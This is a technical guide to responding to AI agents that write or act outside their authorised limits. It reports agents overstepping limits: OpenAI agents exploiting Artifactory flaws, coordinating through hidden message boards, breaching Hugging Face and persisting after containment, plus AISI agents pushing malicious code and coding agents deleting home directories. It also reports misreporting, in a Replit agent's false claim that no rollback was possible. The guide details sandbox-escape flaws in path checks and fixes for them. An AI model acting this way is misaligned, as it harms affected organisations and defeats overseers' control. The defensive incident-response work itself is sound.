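In OpenAI's research environment, agents ran in containers and downloaded software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Many workloads used the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access to fetch them. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file in the store. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the store asking someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

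The agents' credential allowed them to write to the store, so they needed no software flaw to post these notes. They weren't supposed to use the store that way, which makes it much like the shared package cache in the invented case. On the scale above, a note that other agents read and act on would be level 2. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around then.

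On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory through another flaw. They were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for reachable services on a network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, but OpenAI does not explain why.

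The agents installed plugins that let them run commands on the service, and their activity overloaded it late on 4 July. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in only after the overload. On 5 July, they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, with the known vulnerable paths blocked and no shared credential in new workloads. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

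This contained one service, but the same model could still take the same evaluation and still had a package store to probe. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate the significance of the message board. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, with the messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the research model behind these agents while the first board and the internet access were available.

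On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's production servers the following afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker process to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own staff ended the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access.

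Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff didn't yet know that their company's agents were responsible. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. This activity was separate from the chain of events behind the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained full control of a host machine.

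On the same day, agents using a different internal model found the remains of the earlier break-in in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. The remains included material for recovering a signing key that the service used to recognise valid credentials. The agents used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Revoking individual passwords wouldn't have stopped them, because anyone with the signing key could create new credentials. A team dealing with stray files should therefore move leftovers out of every agent's reach and replace any key that could have issued new credentials.

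Preserved evidence then connected the two investigations. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In the first hours of 20 July alone, its staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. Finding every copy of the model took time. OpenAI's staff reported all workloads for that family of models shut down by 23 July, but found another low-traffic version running and stopped it on 29 July.

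Jake Williams, one of the advisers quoted by IANS, called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had missed the later activity after identifying Artifactory as the agents' main target. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is a fair defence for May, when a note in a package store may have looked like a curiosity, but it is weaker for 27 June, when responders had already connected the message board, the network activity and the evaluation. They could have suspended the evaluation then, two weeks before the breach, while they investigated further. Raftari also criticises OpenAI for resuming evaluations before it had connected the separate signals.

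### The UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster a few days later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July from a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity and soon found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the machines involved.

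AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. None of the agents had broken out of a sandbox. An outside connection was therefore not suspicious in itself, and staff had to look at what the agent was doing with it. Similarly, when a team authorises an agent to write almost anywhere, a path check can catch little, so the team has to judge the content of the writes to detect a problem.

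The one-hour figure measures only the time since the alert. AISI found that the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for as long as three days. It eventually identified 19 such actions, in 10 of the 122 runs. Isolating its machines did not remove what the agents had left elsewhere. One agent had posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents had followed them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material. The one-hour figure is AISI's own, and AISI was still settling the scope of an outside review by METR when it published its account.

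Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. That describes AISI well, which had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It describes OpenAI less well because, although OpenAI could certainly have monitored its agents more closely, a monitor did raise the alarm on 27 June and people let the evaluation continue.

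### How fast a team should respond

In its August report, OpenAI set itself two targets. Its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June the evaluation carried on unless somebody found a reason to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic, but under the published procedure people still have to order it. OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

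An incident in September tested both targets. A model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI comfortably met the target for notifying people but missed the one for pausing by roughly two hours.

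| Incident | Unsanctioned activity before the alert | From alert to first stopping runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | more than six weeks on the message board | didn't stop the evaluation |
| OpenAI, 19 July | 11 days since agents regained internet access | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| AISI, 28 July | up to 3 days | all stopped within 1 hour |
| OpenAI, September | up to 15 minutes | about 2.5 hours |

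OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a run. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identifier, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. Once somebody stops the job, the software refuses its requests. It also refuses all requests if Control Room fails, so a breakdown doesn't leave agents running unchecked.

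Cutting off access to the model doesn't fully stop an agent that writes files. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running. A script the agent has already started could go on changing files, so the team still has to freeze the processes on the machine. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results for the kill switch. The 35 seconds also exclude the time people take to decide, which accounted for at least part of the delay in September.

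OpenAI allows 30 minutes to notify and 30 to decide, which would be too long for the invented case. At the rate so far, the agent would make about 20 more escapes in that hour. Since the path check is exact and a freeze is reversible, the harness could automatically suspend a run at its first write outside the authorised area and let a person decide whether it should continue. Most policies are out of date, so this would interrupt some harmless runs every day. The team could reduce the interruptions by freezing automatically only at levels 2 and 3, but it would have to check events as they arrive instead of once an hour.

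## Finding and undoing the changes, and telling those affected

In the invented case, the team has stopped the agent and copied the evidence, so it can begin repairs once it knows everything that changed. The alert listed 14 paths outside the working directory, but it didn't show whether the recorder had missed anything or which programs and people had since used the files.

### Listing every change

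The team starts with the file events from every process in the run, including any job that another service started for the agent. Many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it, so one change can produce several events. The team therefore reduces the events to one line per file, showing the file's state before the run, its state now and the program that changed it. Deleted files need a line too, and are easy to overlook because a search of the current folders won't find them.

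The team then checks this list against a comparison of the folders before and after the run. The two can disagree in several ways:

- An event with no lasting difference usually means a temporary file, such as the one the test runner created and deleted in /tmp.
- A difference with no event means that the recorder missed a write or that somebody else made the change. Until the team knows which, it can't treat the list as complete.
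- If a file changed again after the agent's last write, somebody else has probably edited it. Restoring the old version would destroy that person's work.

Finally, the team traces what used the changed files. It lists every process that read one of them after the change, adds every file those processes wrote afterwards, and repeats the search from those files until nothing new turns up. The result overstates the spread, because a program can read a file without the contents affecting anything it writes. The team also has to ask people, since somebody may have copied a setting by hand.

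This search needs records of reads, which many teams don't keep because programs read far more files than they write. The package manager's log, service restart times and the list of shells opened since the change can partly replace those records. A file's last-access time is weaker evidence. Under Linux's usual settings, the first read after a change updates it but further reads that day may not, so it can show that something read the file, but not what read it or how often.

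In the invented case, the comparison confirms the 13 escapes and shows no others. The install command that caused ten of them ran at minute 12, and the agent edited the three billing files between minutes 20 and 24. Two other agents then installed packages from the cache. Two shells ran the altered script, one belonging to a colleague and one to the second of those agents. The billing service reloaded its settings at minute 30 and sent 40 customers a payment reminder with the wrong due date.

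### Restoring, rebuilding and accepting a loss

The team can restore a file if a trustworthy earlier copy exists. If the file is under version control, the team retrieves the last version committed before the run, which won't include uncommitted edits. If the agent could write to the .git folder, the copy on the team's server is safer than the local one. For other files, the team can restore individual files from a snapshot. Rolling back the whole disk would also discard everyone else's work since the snapshot. The file's owner should see the differences before the team replaces anything. Afterwards, the file's hash, owner and permissions should match those of the earlier copy.

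Restoring file by file works only if the list of changed files is complete. If the agent had administrator rights, or the recorder dropped events, the team should discard the environment and build a new one from a clean image. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include rebuilding from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, container images and tool settings.

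Whether to rebuild the machine depends partly on the time at stake. Suppose rebuilding takes *C* hours, an overlooked change would lose the team *H* hours, and *p* is the probability that the list of changes has missed one. Rebuilding is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*. If a rebuild takes two hours and a missed change would lose the team 100, rebuilding is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. Few teams could be 98% sure that their list was complete after an agent had controlled the machine.

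Some effects can't be undone, either because no earlier copy survives or because something has already left the machine. The invented case includes both.

| Files | Repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache (9) | Delete all nine and let the package manager download them again | Two other agents have installed from it |
| /work/billing, under version control (2) | Restore both, and merge a colleague's later edit into one | The 40 reminders, which nobody can recall |
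| /work/billing, not under version control (1) | Restore from last night's snapshot | The owner's edits from this morning, which are lost |
| Start-up script (1) | Restore from last night's snapshot | Two open shells still have the altered settings in memory |

The two agents that used the cache need different treatment. Eight of the nine files match the hashes that the package registry publishes. The ninth has no published hash because the installer built it on the machine. The first agent installed only matching packages, so the team clears it. The second installed the ninth package and then wrote 31 files. The team has no evidence that the package is faulty, but rebuilding that agent's environment takes minutes, so the team rebuilds it and has someone review the 31 files before anyone uses them.

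The altered script made new shells search for programs first in a folder inside /work/app. That folder was within the authorised area, but programs in it could now run with a colleague's permissions. Process events show that the colleague's shell ran nothing from the folder, so closing that shell is enough.

### When a whole home directory goes

Coding agents have caused much larger losses with a single command. In December 2025 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped his Mac while tidying an old code repository. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the command, which deleted three project folders and then ~/, the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory. Docker writes that the files could not be recovered because the Mac's solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents and so has an interest in a frightening example,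 but its explanation is plausible because modern drives clear deleted data in the background, which often prevents recovery software from working.

Similar reports followed in July 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, as saying that most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point the variable that holds the home directory's location to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that the investor Matt Shumer reported losing most of the files in his home directory. The developer Joey Kudish also lost files from his, but eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that he recovered from backups.

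Whether a deletion is permanent therefore depends largely on whether copies existed before the agent ran. Docker describes another user who lost 15 years of family photos to an agent. The agent's commands bypassed the Mac's Trash, but he got the photos back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. A team should look for such copies first and switch off any automatic clean-up, because retention periods keep running during an investigation.

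### Why the agent's own account can't settle the matter

Asking an agent what it changed is quick, but its answer may be wrong about whether the changes can be undone. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software development online, when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent admitted the deletion and called it a catastrophic failure. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

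Lemkin couldn't tell whether the agent had made up its answer or didn't know what Replit's service could do, but it made no difference to the repair. He told Fortune that if it happened again he would challenge the agent's claim about the deletion. A confession tends to be persuasive, but an agent that correctly reports what it did can still be wrong about whether anyone can reverse it.

The Replit case also shows why the evidence has to be copied before a repair. According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback affects the user's edits as well as the agent's, database changes, and the context of the conversation with the AI. A user who rolled back immediately might recover the data but lose the record of how it disappeared.

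An agent's account of itself can show investigators where to look, so a co-founder of the security company Mitiga is a little too strict in arguing, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that it is a claim rather than evidence. In the December case, Claude identified the destructive command after the user gave it the log, and anyone could check its answer against the log. The US agencies' practices include having people verify key facts and having models from a different family cross-check them. If an agent says a file can't be restored, the simplest test is to try restoring a copy in a separate folder.

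### Whether the agent should repair its own damage

An agent can act within seconds, and it already has the tools and the history of the run. In *AIR*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system that relies on these advantages. Developers give the agent rules with three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that says what to do. In one example, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code, the check is whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

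After each tool call, the agent runs the checks for any rule whose trigger matches, using the current state of its environment and its recent history. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future runs.

All the agents used GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers tested the code agent on 25 categories of risky behaviour, with 30 tasks and one handwritten rule for each. Across all categories, 567 tasks led to an incident, and the agent detected 542 of them, or about 96%. The researchers judged by hand whether an incident had happened and whether the response was adequate. On average the agent took about 7 seconds to check for an incident and 10.5 seconds to respond, roughly as long as the task step itself.

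The repair results cover only seven of the 25 categories. Xiao and colleagues marked repair as inapplicable in the other 18 because they considered the damage irreversible. Those 18 include deleting sensitive files, which a team with a backup could restore, and several kinds of faulty code, which someone could presumably rewrite. In the seven categories, the agent repaired all 122 incidents it detected. Three of the seven resemble stray file writes: writing risky content into files (28 incidents), copying sensitive files (14), and adding a risky command to a shell's start-up file (two). The start-up file category is the closest to the altered script in the invented case, but its result is based on only those two incidents.

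When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection in the code tasks fell to 84.6%, so about 86 of 557 incidents went undetected. Some of GPT-5's remedies were also unrealistic, such as telling the agent to restore a file it had deleted.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test the code agent for false alarms. They found none in 50 safe simulated household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, although the agent completed only eight of the browser tasks. Zero in 50 is consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. False alarms also do more harm here than in a monitor that only notifies staff, because the agent acts on them. If it wrongly applied the example rule, it would delete a file that somebody needed.

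A further comparison supports writing the remedy in advance. When the agent had to work out its own repair, its success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in household tasks and from 97.7% to 76.6% in browser tasks. Xiao and colleagues left the code agent out of this comparison too, because so much of its damage was irreversible.

In a test of the new blocking rules, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds of the same 100 code tasks. But repeating the tasks mainly tests whether the agent can avoid mistakes it has already made, and the experiment didn't measure how many harmless code tasks the rules would have blocked.

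*AIR* shows that an agent with clear instructions can clean up simple damage quickly. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has strayed on its own, because the researchers gave the code agent risky instructions. An agent that wrote to /work/billing because it misunderstood its task may also misunderstand the repair. The researchers also measured success by whether the final state was safe, and a folder can be safe without having its earlier contents restored.

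In the invented case, self-repair would mean unfreezing the agent and giving it permission to write where it had no authority to write. It would be better for a simple script, running under a separate account, to restore an approved list of files. A fresh agent could help draft the list if a person checks it against the file events. Self-repair might be acceptable for a level 1 write that created a new file nothing has read. Deleting that file is hard to get wrong, provided that the harness keeps a copy and confirms that the agent deleted nothing else.

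### Whom to tell, and when

Responders should first tell the owners of the altered files. At level 2 or above, they should do this within the hour, even if nobody knows the cause yet, because the owners may be about to use or overwrite the files. The owners need to know which paths were affected, when the files changed, what changed and how far the repair has progressed. In the invented case, the billing team can also tell responders that one file had recent edits that are missing from the snapshot.

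As soon as the team knows who used the files, it should tell them what happened and what to close, rebuild or check. The 40 customers need a corrected due date the same day. The team doesn't need to tell them which model was involved unless they ask.

Suppliers need to know when their product may have contributed. If the harness computed the wrong limit, other customers are probably exposed, so the team should report the fault privately to its supplier, include the version and settings, and allow time for a repair. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* that contacting a product's users before going public may often be right. The model's supplier will already know about the incident, because the team asked it to keep its records of the run.

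Outsiders have often waited much longer. By the TechRadar article's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Under the US agencies' practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them to reach another target.

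### What the AI laws require

A team may also have to notify a regulator. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. AI law places formal reporting duties mostly on companies that build models or high-risk systems, so a team that only uses a coding agent will seldom have such a duty under it.

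The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice suggests deadlines for the model makers that sign it. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach.

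| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 2 to 15 days for a first report, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
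| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

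Legislators keep amending these rules, so a team's lawyers should check the current wording before an incident rather than during one.

A contained file write would almost never meet these definitions. The invented case involves 40 wrong due dates, but no injury, critical infrastructure or serious property damage. A write might meet the definitions if the altered file controlled a power station, or if the agent wiped a company's only copy of valuable data. California's deception clause comes closest to covering an agent that edits its logs to hide a write, but the developer would still have to conclude that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

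Data-protection law is more likely to apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a security failure that leads to the accidental loss or alteration of personal data is a breach. The organisation responsible for the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless harm to the people concerned is unlikely. The three billing files contained settings rather than customer records, so the team probably has nothing to report, but it should write down how it reached that conclusion. Contracts with customers may set shorter deadlines than the law.

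The US agencies also invite voluntary reports, using a broader definition. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a control incident involves significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The 13 writes broke a written policy, and the change to the start-up script was arguably significant. The writes must also have been uninstructed, which rules out anything the agent did because hostile text told it to, so the team can't fully apply the definition until it knows what caused them.

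### How long companies take to go public

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew, it held 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, covering July 2025 to September 2026. Companies disclosed the incidents a median of 70 days after the agent's first action. They fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven), so an outside team trying to learn from most of these incidents would not know which model to test.

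The 70-day median is a poor target for a team dealing with a stray file write. The count starts with the agent's first action, so it includes the time before anyone noticed. A company that discovered an incident after 60 days and announced it ten days later would match the median. The ledger also contains only incidents that became public. If 20 others have stayed secret, the median for all 79 would be the 40th-fastest disclosure in the ledger instead of the 30th, which could be considerably slower. Finally, the median measures time to public disclosure, and a company may have privately told the people whose systems were affected weeks earlier.

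## Finding the technical cause

The team in the invented case has restored the files and warned their owners, but the harness would still allow the same 13 writes. Investigators can start by asking which layer should have blocked each write and what information that layer had. The harness should check the path of any edit made with its own tool, and the operating system should apply its rules to any write by a shell command. Either layer can work as its programmers intended and still allow a write outside the working directory, if it receives the wrong limit or checks a different file from the one the write finally reaches.

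### Four steps to a diagnosis

1. Reconstruct the writable area at the moment of the write. A settings file shows only what somebody asked for, so the team compares the policy with the sandbox's own list of writable folders. If nobody saved that list, the team can start the same harness version with the same merged settings and inspect the sandbox it builds.
2. Resolve the path as the operating system did. The kernel follows a path one folder at a time and replaces each symbolic link with its target. A process in a container may also find a different folder at the same path. The team should therefore work on the preserved snapshot, inside the same kind of sandbox, because links may have changed since the run.
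3. Repeat the write without the model. A short script sends the harness the same tool call, aimed at a harmless test file in a copy of the environment. It should do this once for each tool the agent used.
4. Ask why the tests missed the fault. Often they never created the condition that triggers it, and other faults of the same kind may be hidden for the same reason.

Replacing the model with a script makes ordinary debugging possible, because the script sends the same call every time and the harness should handle it the same way. If the results vary, timing is probably involved, and the script needs to run many times. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 runs.

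The results narrow down the cause:

| Was the file inside the writable area? | Repeated write | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the settings asked for that | succeeds | the configuration |
| Yes, but the settings asked for less | succeeds | how the harness computes the limit |
| No | always succeeds | the path check, or a tool that the limit doesn't cover |
| No | sometimes succeeds | a gap between checking the path and using it |
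| No | always fails | another program that made the write, or a limit that was off during the run |

### A limit that the model could choose

The closest documented match for the invented case is a flaw in Codex CLI, listed as CVE-2025-59532 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. A coding agent has two directories that programmers can easily confuse. The user starts the session in one, and the model may name another for an individual command, for instance to run tests in a subfolder. According to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat the directory named by the model as the root of the writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started. The model then in effect chose the sandbox's limit, so the agent could write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The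 separate block on network access still worked.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0. Codex now resolves the path to its real location and bases the boundary on where the user started the session, regardless of the directory the model specifies. According to OpenAI's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the problem, and users of the Codex extension for code editors should install version 0.4.12. The fix still depends on the user starting Codex in the right directory, since starting it in /work makes /work/billing writable too.

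Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, had nearly the same flaw until version 3.0. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) explains that the sandbox let each command write to its own working directory, which the agent could set outside the workspace. The record appeared in June 2026, nine months after OpenAI's advisory, so other harnesses may also have the error.

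In the invented case, the team's merged settings list only /work/app and /tmp, which rules out a configuration mistake. But the sandbox's folder list marks all of /work as writable. In the transcript, the model's first command, a directory listing, specified /work as the directory to run in. To find out whether that request widened the limit, the team runs a script, with no model involved, that specifies a directory in its first call and then tries to create a test file in /work/billing.

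| Directory named in the first call | Test write with the editing tool | Test write with a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| /work/app | refused | refused |
| /work | allowed | allowed |

The harness had computed the limit wrongly, as in Codex. Its path check allowed the three billing edits, and the operating system's rules allowed the ten writes by the install command. Both layers took their root from the same wrong value, which explains all 13 escapes. Having two layers didn't help, because neither had an independent record of where the agent was allowed to write.

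The harness's own tests had always specified the directory where the session started. When the specified directory and the starting directory are the same, a faulty harness gives the same results as a correct one. A test using two different directories would have exposed the fault in seconds. The team sends its script to the supplier.

### A path check with four faults

A harness can also start with the right limit and apply it badly. The following check contains four errors, each of which developers have made in a real product:

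```
write_file(path, data, directory_from_model):
    root = directory_from_model
    try:     real = resolve(path)
    except:  real = path
    if real starts with root:
        open(path) and write data
```

Taking the root from the model is the Codex error. The other three concern the path.

Checking whether a path starts with /work/app compares only text, so the check accepts /work/app-old/notes.txt even though /work/app-old is a separate folder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), early versions of Anthropic's Claude Code matched prefixes in this way instead of comparing resolved paths, until Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.2.111. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* records the same kind of mistake in a widely copied example of a file server for agents, part of the Model Context Protocol project. A sound check compares paths folder by folder and rejects this one because "app"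 and "app-old" are different names. Investigators should also test their monitor for this fault, because if it uses the same comparison as the harness, it will raise no alert when the harness allows a write to /work/app-old.

The "except" line determines what happens when the path can't be resolved. Before version 3.0, Cursor resolved the target of a write to confirm that it was inside the workspace. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), when resolution failed, Cursor used the original path and wrote without asking for approval. Developers may write such a fallback because agents often create new files, and a file that doesn't exist yet can't be resolved. But the original path may pass through a symbolic link that leads outside the workspace. For a new file, the harness should resolve the parent folder instead, and it should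 refuse the write if that fails too.

Finally, the code resolves the path and approves the result, but then gives the original path to the operating system, which resolves it again. If another process changes a link between the two steps, the agent can write to a location that was never checked. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had this flaw when writing through one of its sandboxes. Corgea's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* describes the fix in version 2026.4.22. OpenClaw now checks the real target against the permitted root, refuses unsafe links, and writes through functions confined to that root.

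Severity scores do little to show which flaw caused an incident. They estimate how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much harm would follow, whereas a team with a stray file needs to know whether its agent triggered the flaw by accident. Only the team's own records can show that. The scores can also vary by source. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) rates the OpenClaw flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.6, or critical, under the same major version of the scoring system.

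A sound version of the check avoids all four errors:

```
at session start:
    root = open_folder("/work/app")      # chosen by the user

write_file(relative_path, data):
    file = open_beneath(root, relative_path)
    if the open failed:               refuse
    if file has more than one name:   refuse
    write data to file                # not to the path
```

The harness opens the permitted folder once, before the model acts. It then has the kernel open the target file inside that folder, without emptying the file, and writes to the file the kernel opened. It never compares paths as text, and it resolves the path only once. A second permitted folder, such as /tmp, must be opened separately.

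The test for more than one name detects hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so /work/app/notes.txt and /work/billing/config.py could be the same file. Editing the notes would then change the billing settings, even though the path the agent used is inside /work/app. Refusing all files with more than one name may block legitimate edits, because some package managers use hard links to save disk space.

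OpenClaw's developers took a similar approach to reading files. According to Corgea's *OpenShell FS bridge reads pin and verify the opened file*, OpenClaw now opens a file and then checks that the opened file lies within the permitted root.

### Letting the kernel decide

The faults in comparing and resolving paths all occur because the harness predicts where a write will land before the kernel determines where it actually lands. Developers can remove the need for this prediction by having the kernel enforce the limit during the write. Linux has three mechanisms for this.

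The open_beneath function in the sound check uses directory-relative opening. When the harness opens /work/app, it receives a handle that refers to the folder itself rather than to its name. The Linux call openat2 can open a file relative to that handle, with an option that makes the kernel refuse any path that leaves the folder, whether through "..", a full path or a symbolic link. The kernel checks the path while following it, so another process can't change the path between the check and the opening of the file.

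This protects only the files that the harness opens in this way. Shell commands open their own files without involving the harness. Deleting, renaming and creating folders use other calls, so the harness has to open the parent folder safely and then act on a name inside it. Developers can easily protect some operations and forget others. OpenClaw already had defences based on file handles, but according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41338*, its functions for applying patches, removing files and making folders still checked a path and then acted on it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32319*, which appears to describe the same flaw, reports that the maintainers accepted the fault in those three operations but thought the draft report overstated its scope by including broader editing functions. They fixed it in version 2026.3.31.

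Landlock covers shell commands too. It lets the harness restrict each command to a list of folders and the operations allowed beneath each one. Any program the command starts inherits these limits and can't lift them. If a command that may write only in /work/app tries to write through a symbolic link to /work/billing, the kernel checks the link's target and blocks the write.

Landlock rules only grant access, so a team that makes /work/app writable can't add an exception that keeps its .git folder read-only. The team would have to grant write access to the other subfolders one by one. Files that a process had open before the restriction began stay open. Landlock has also traditionally not restricted changes to a file's permissions or owner.

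A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own arrangement of folders, and bubblewrap uses mount namespaces to build its sandboxes. The harness can mount the whole disk as read-only, then /work/app as writable, then /work/app/.git as read-only. It can also leave out /work/billing, so the sandboxed processes have no path to it.

A mount can only cover something that exists, though. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* reports that before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox did not properly protect a settings file if the file was missing when the session started. The folder around it was writable. Developers can avoid this by creating an empty file before adding the mount, or by making the whole folder read-only.

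Landlock and mount namespaces restrict only the processes that the harness starts inside them, and in many products the harness itself runs outside. Claude Code had a flaw of this kind until version 2.1.64. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* explains that a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link to a location outside the workspace. The command couldn't write through the link, but Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox and could write through it without asking the user. An investigator who tested the sandbox alone would have found it working correctly, because the flaw appears only if the script in step 3 uses the same tools in the same order as the agent.

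None of the three mechanisms would have prevented the Codex flaw or the escapes in the invented case. The kernel enforces whatever root the harness passes it, so if the harness passes /work, the kernel will enforce the wrong limit.

### Gaps in a list of prohibitions

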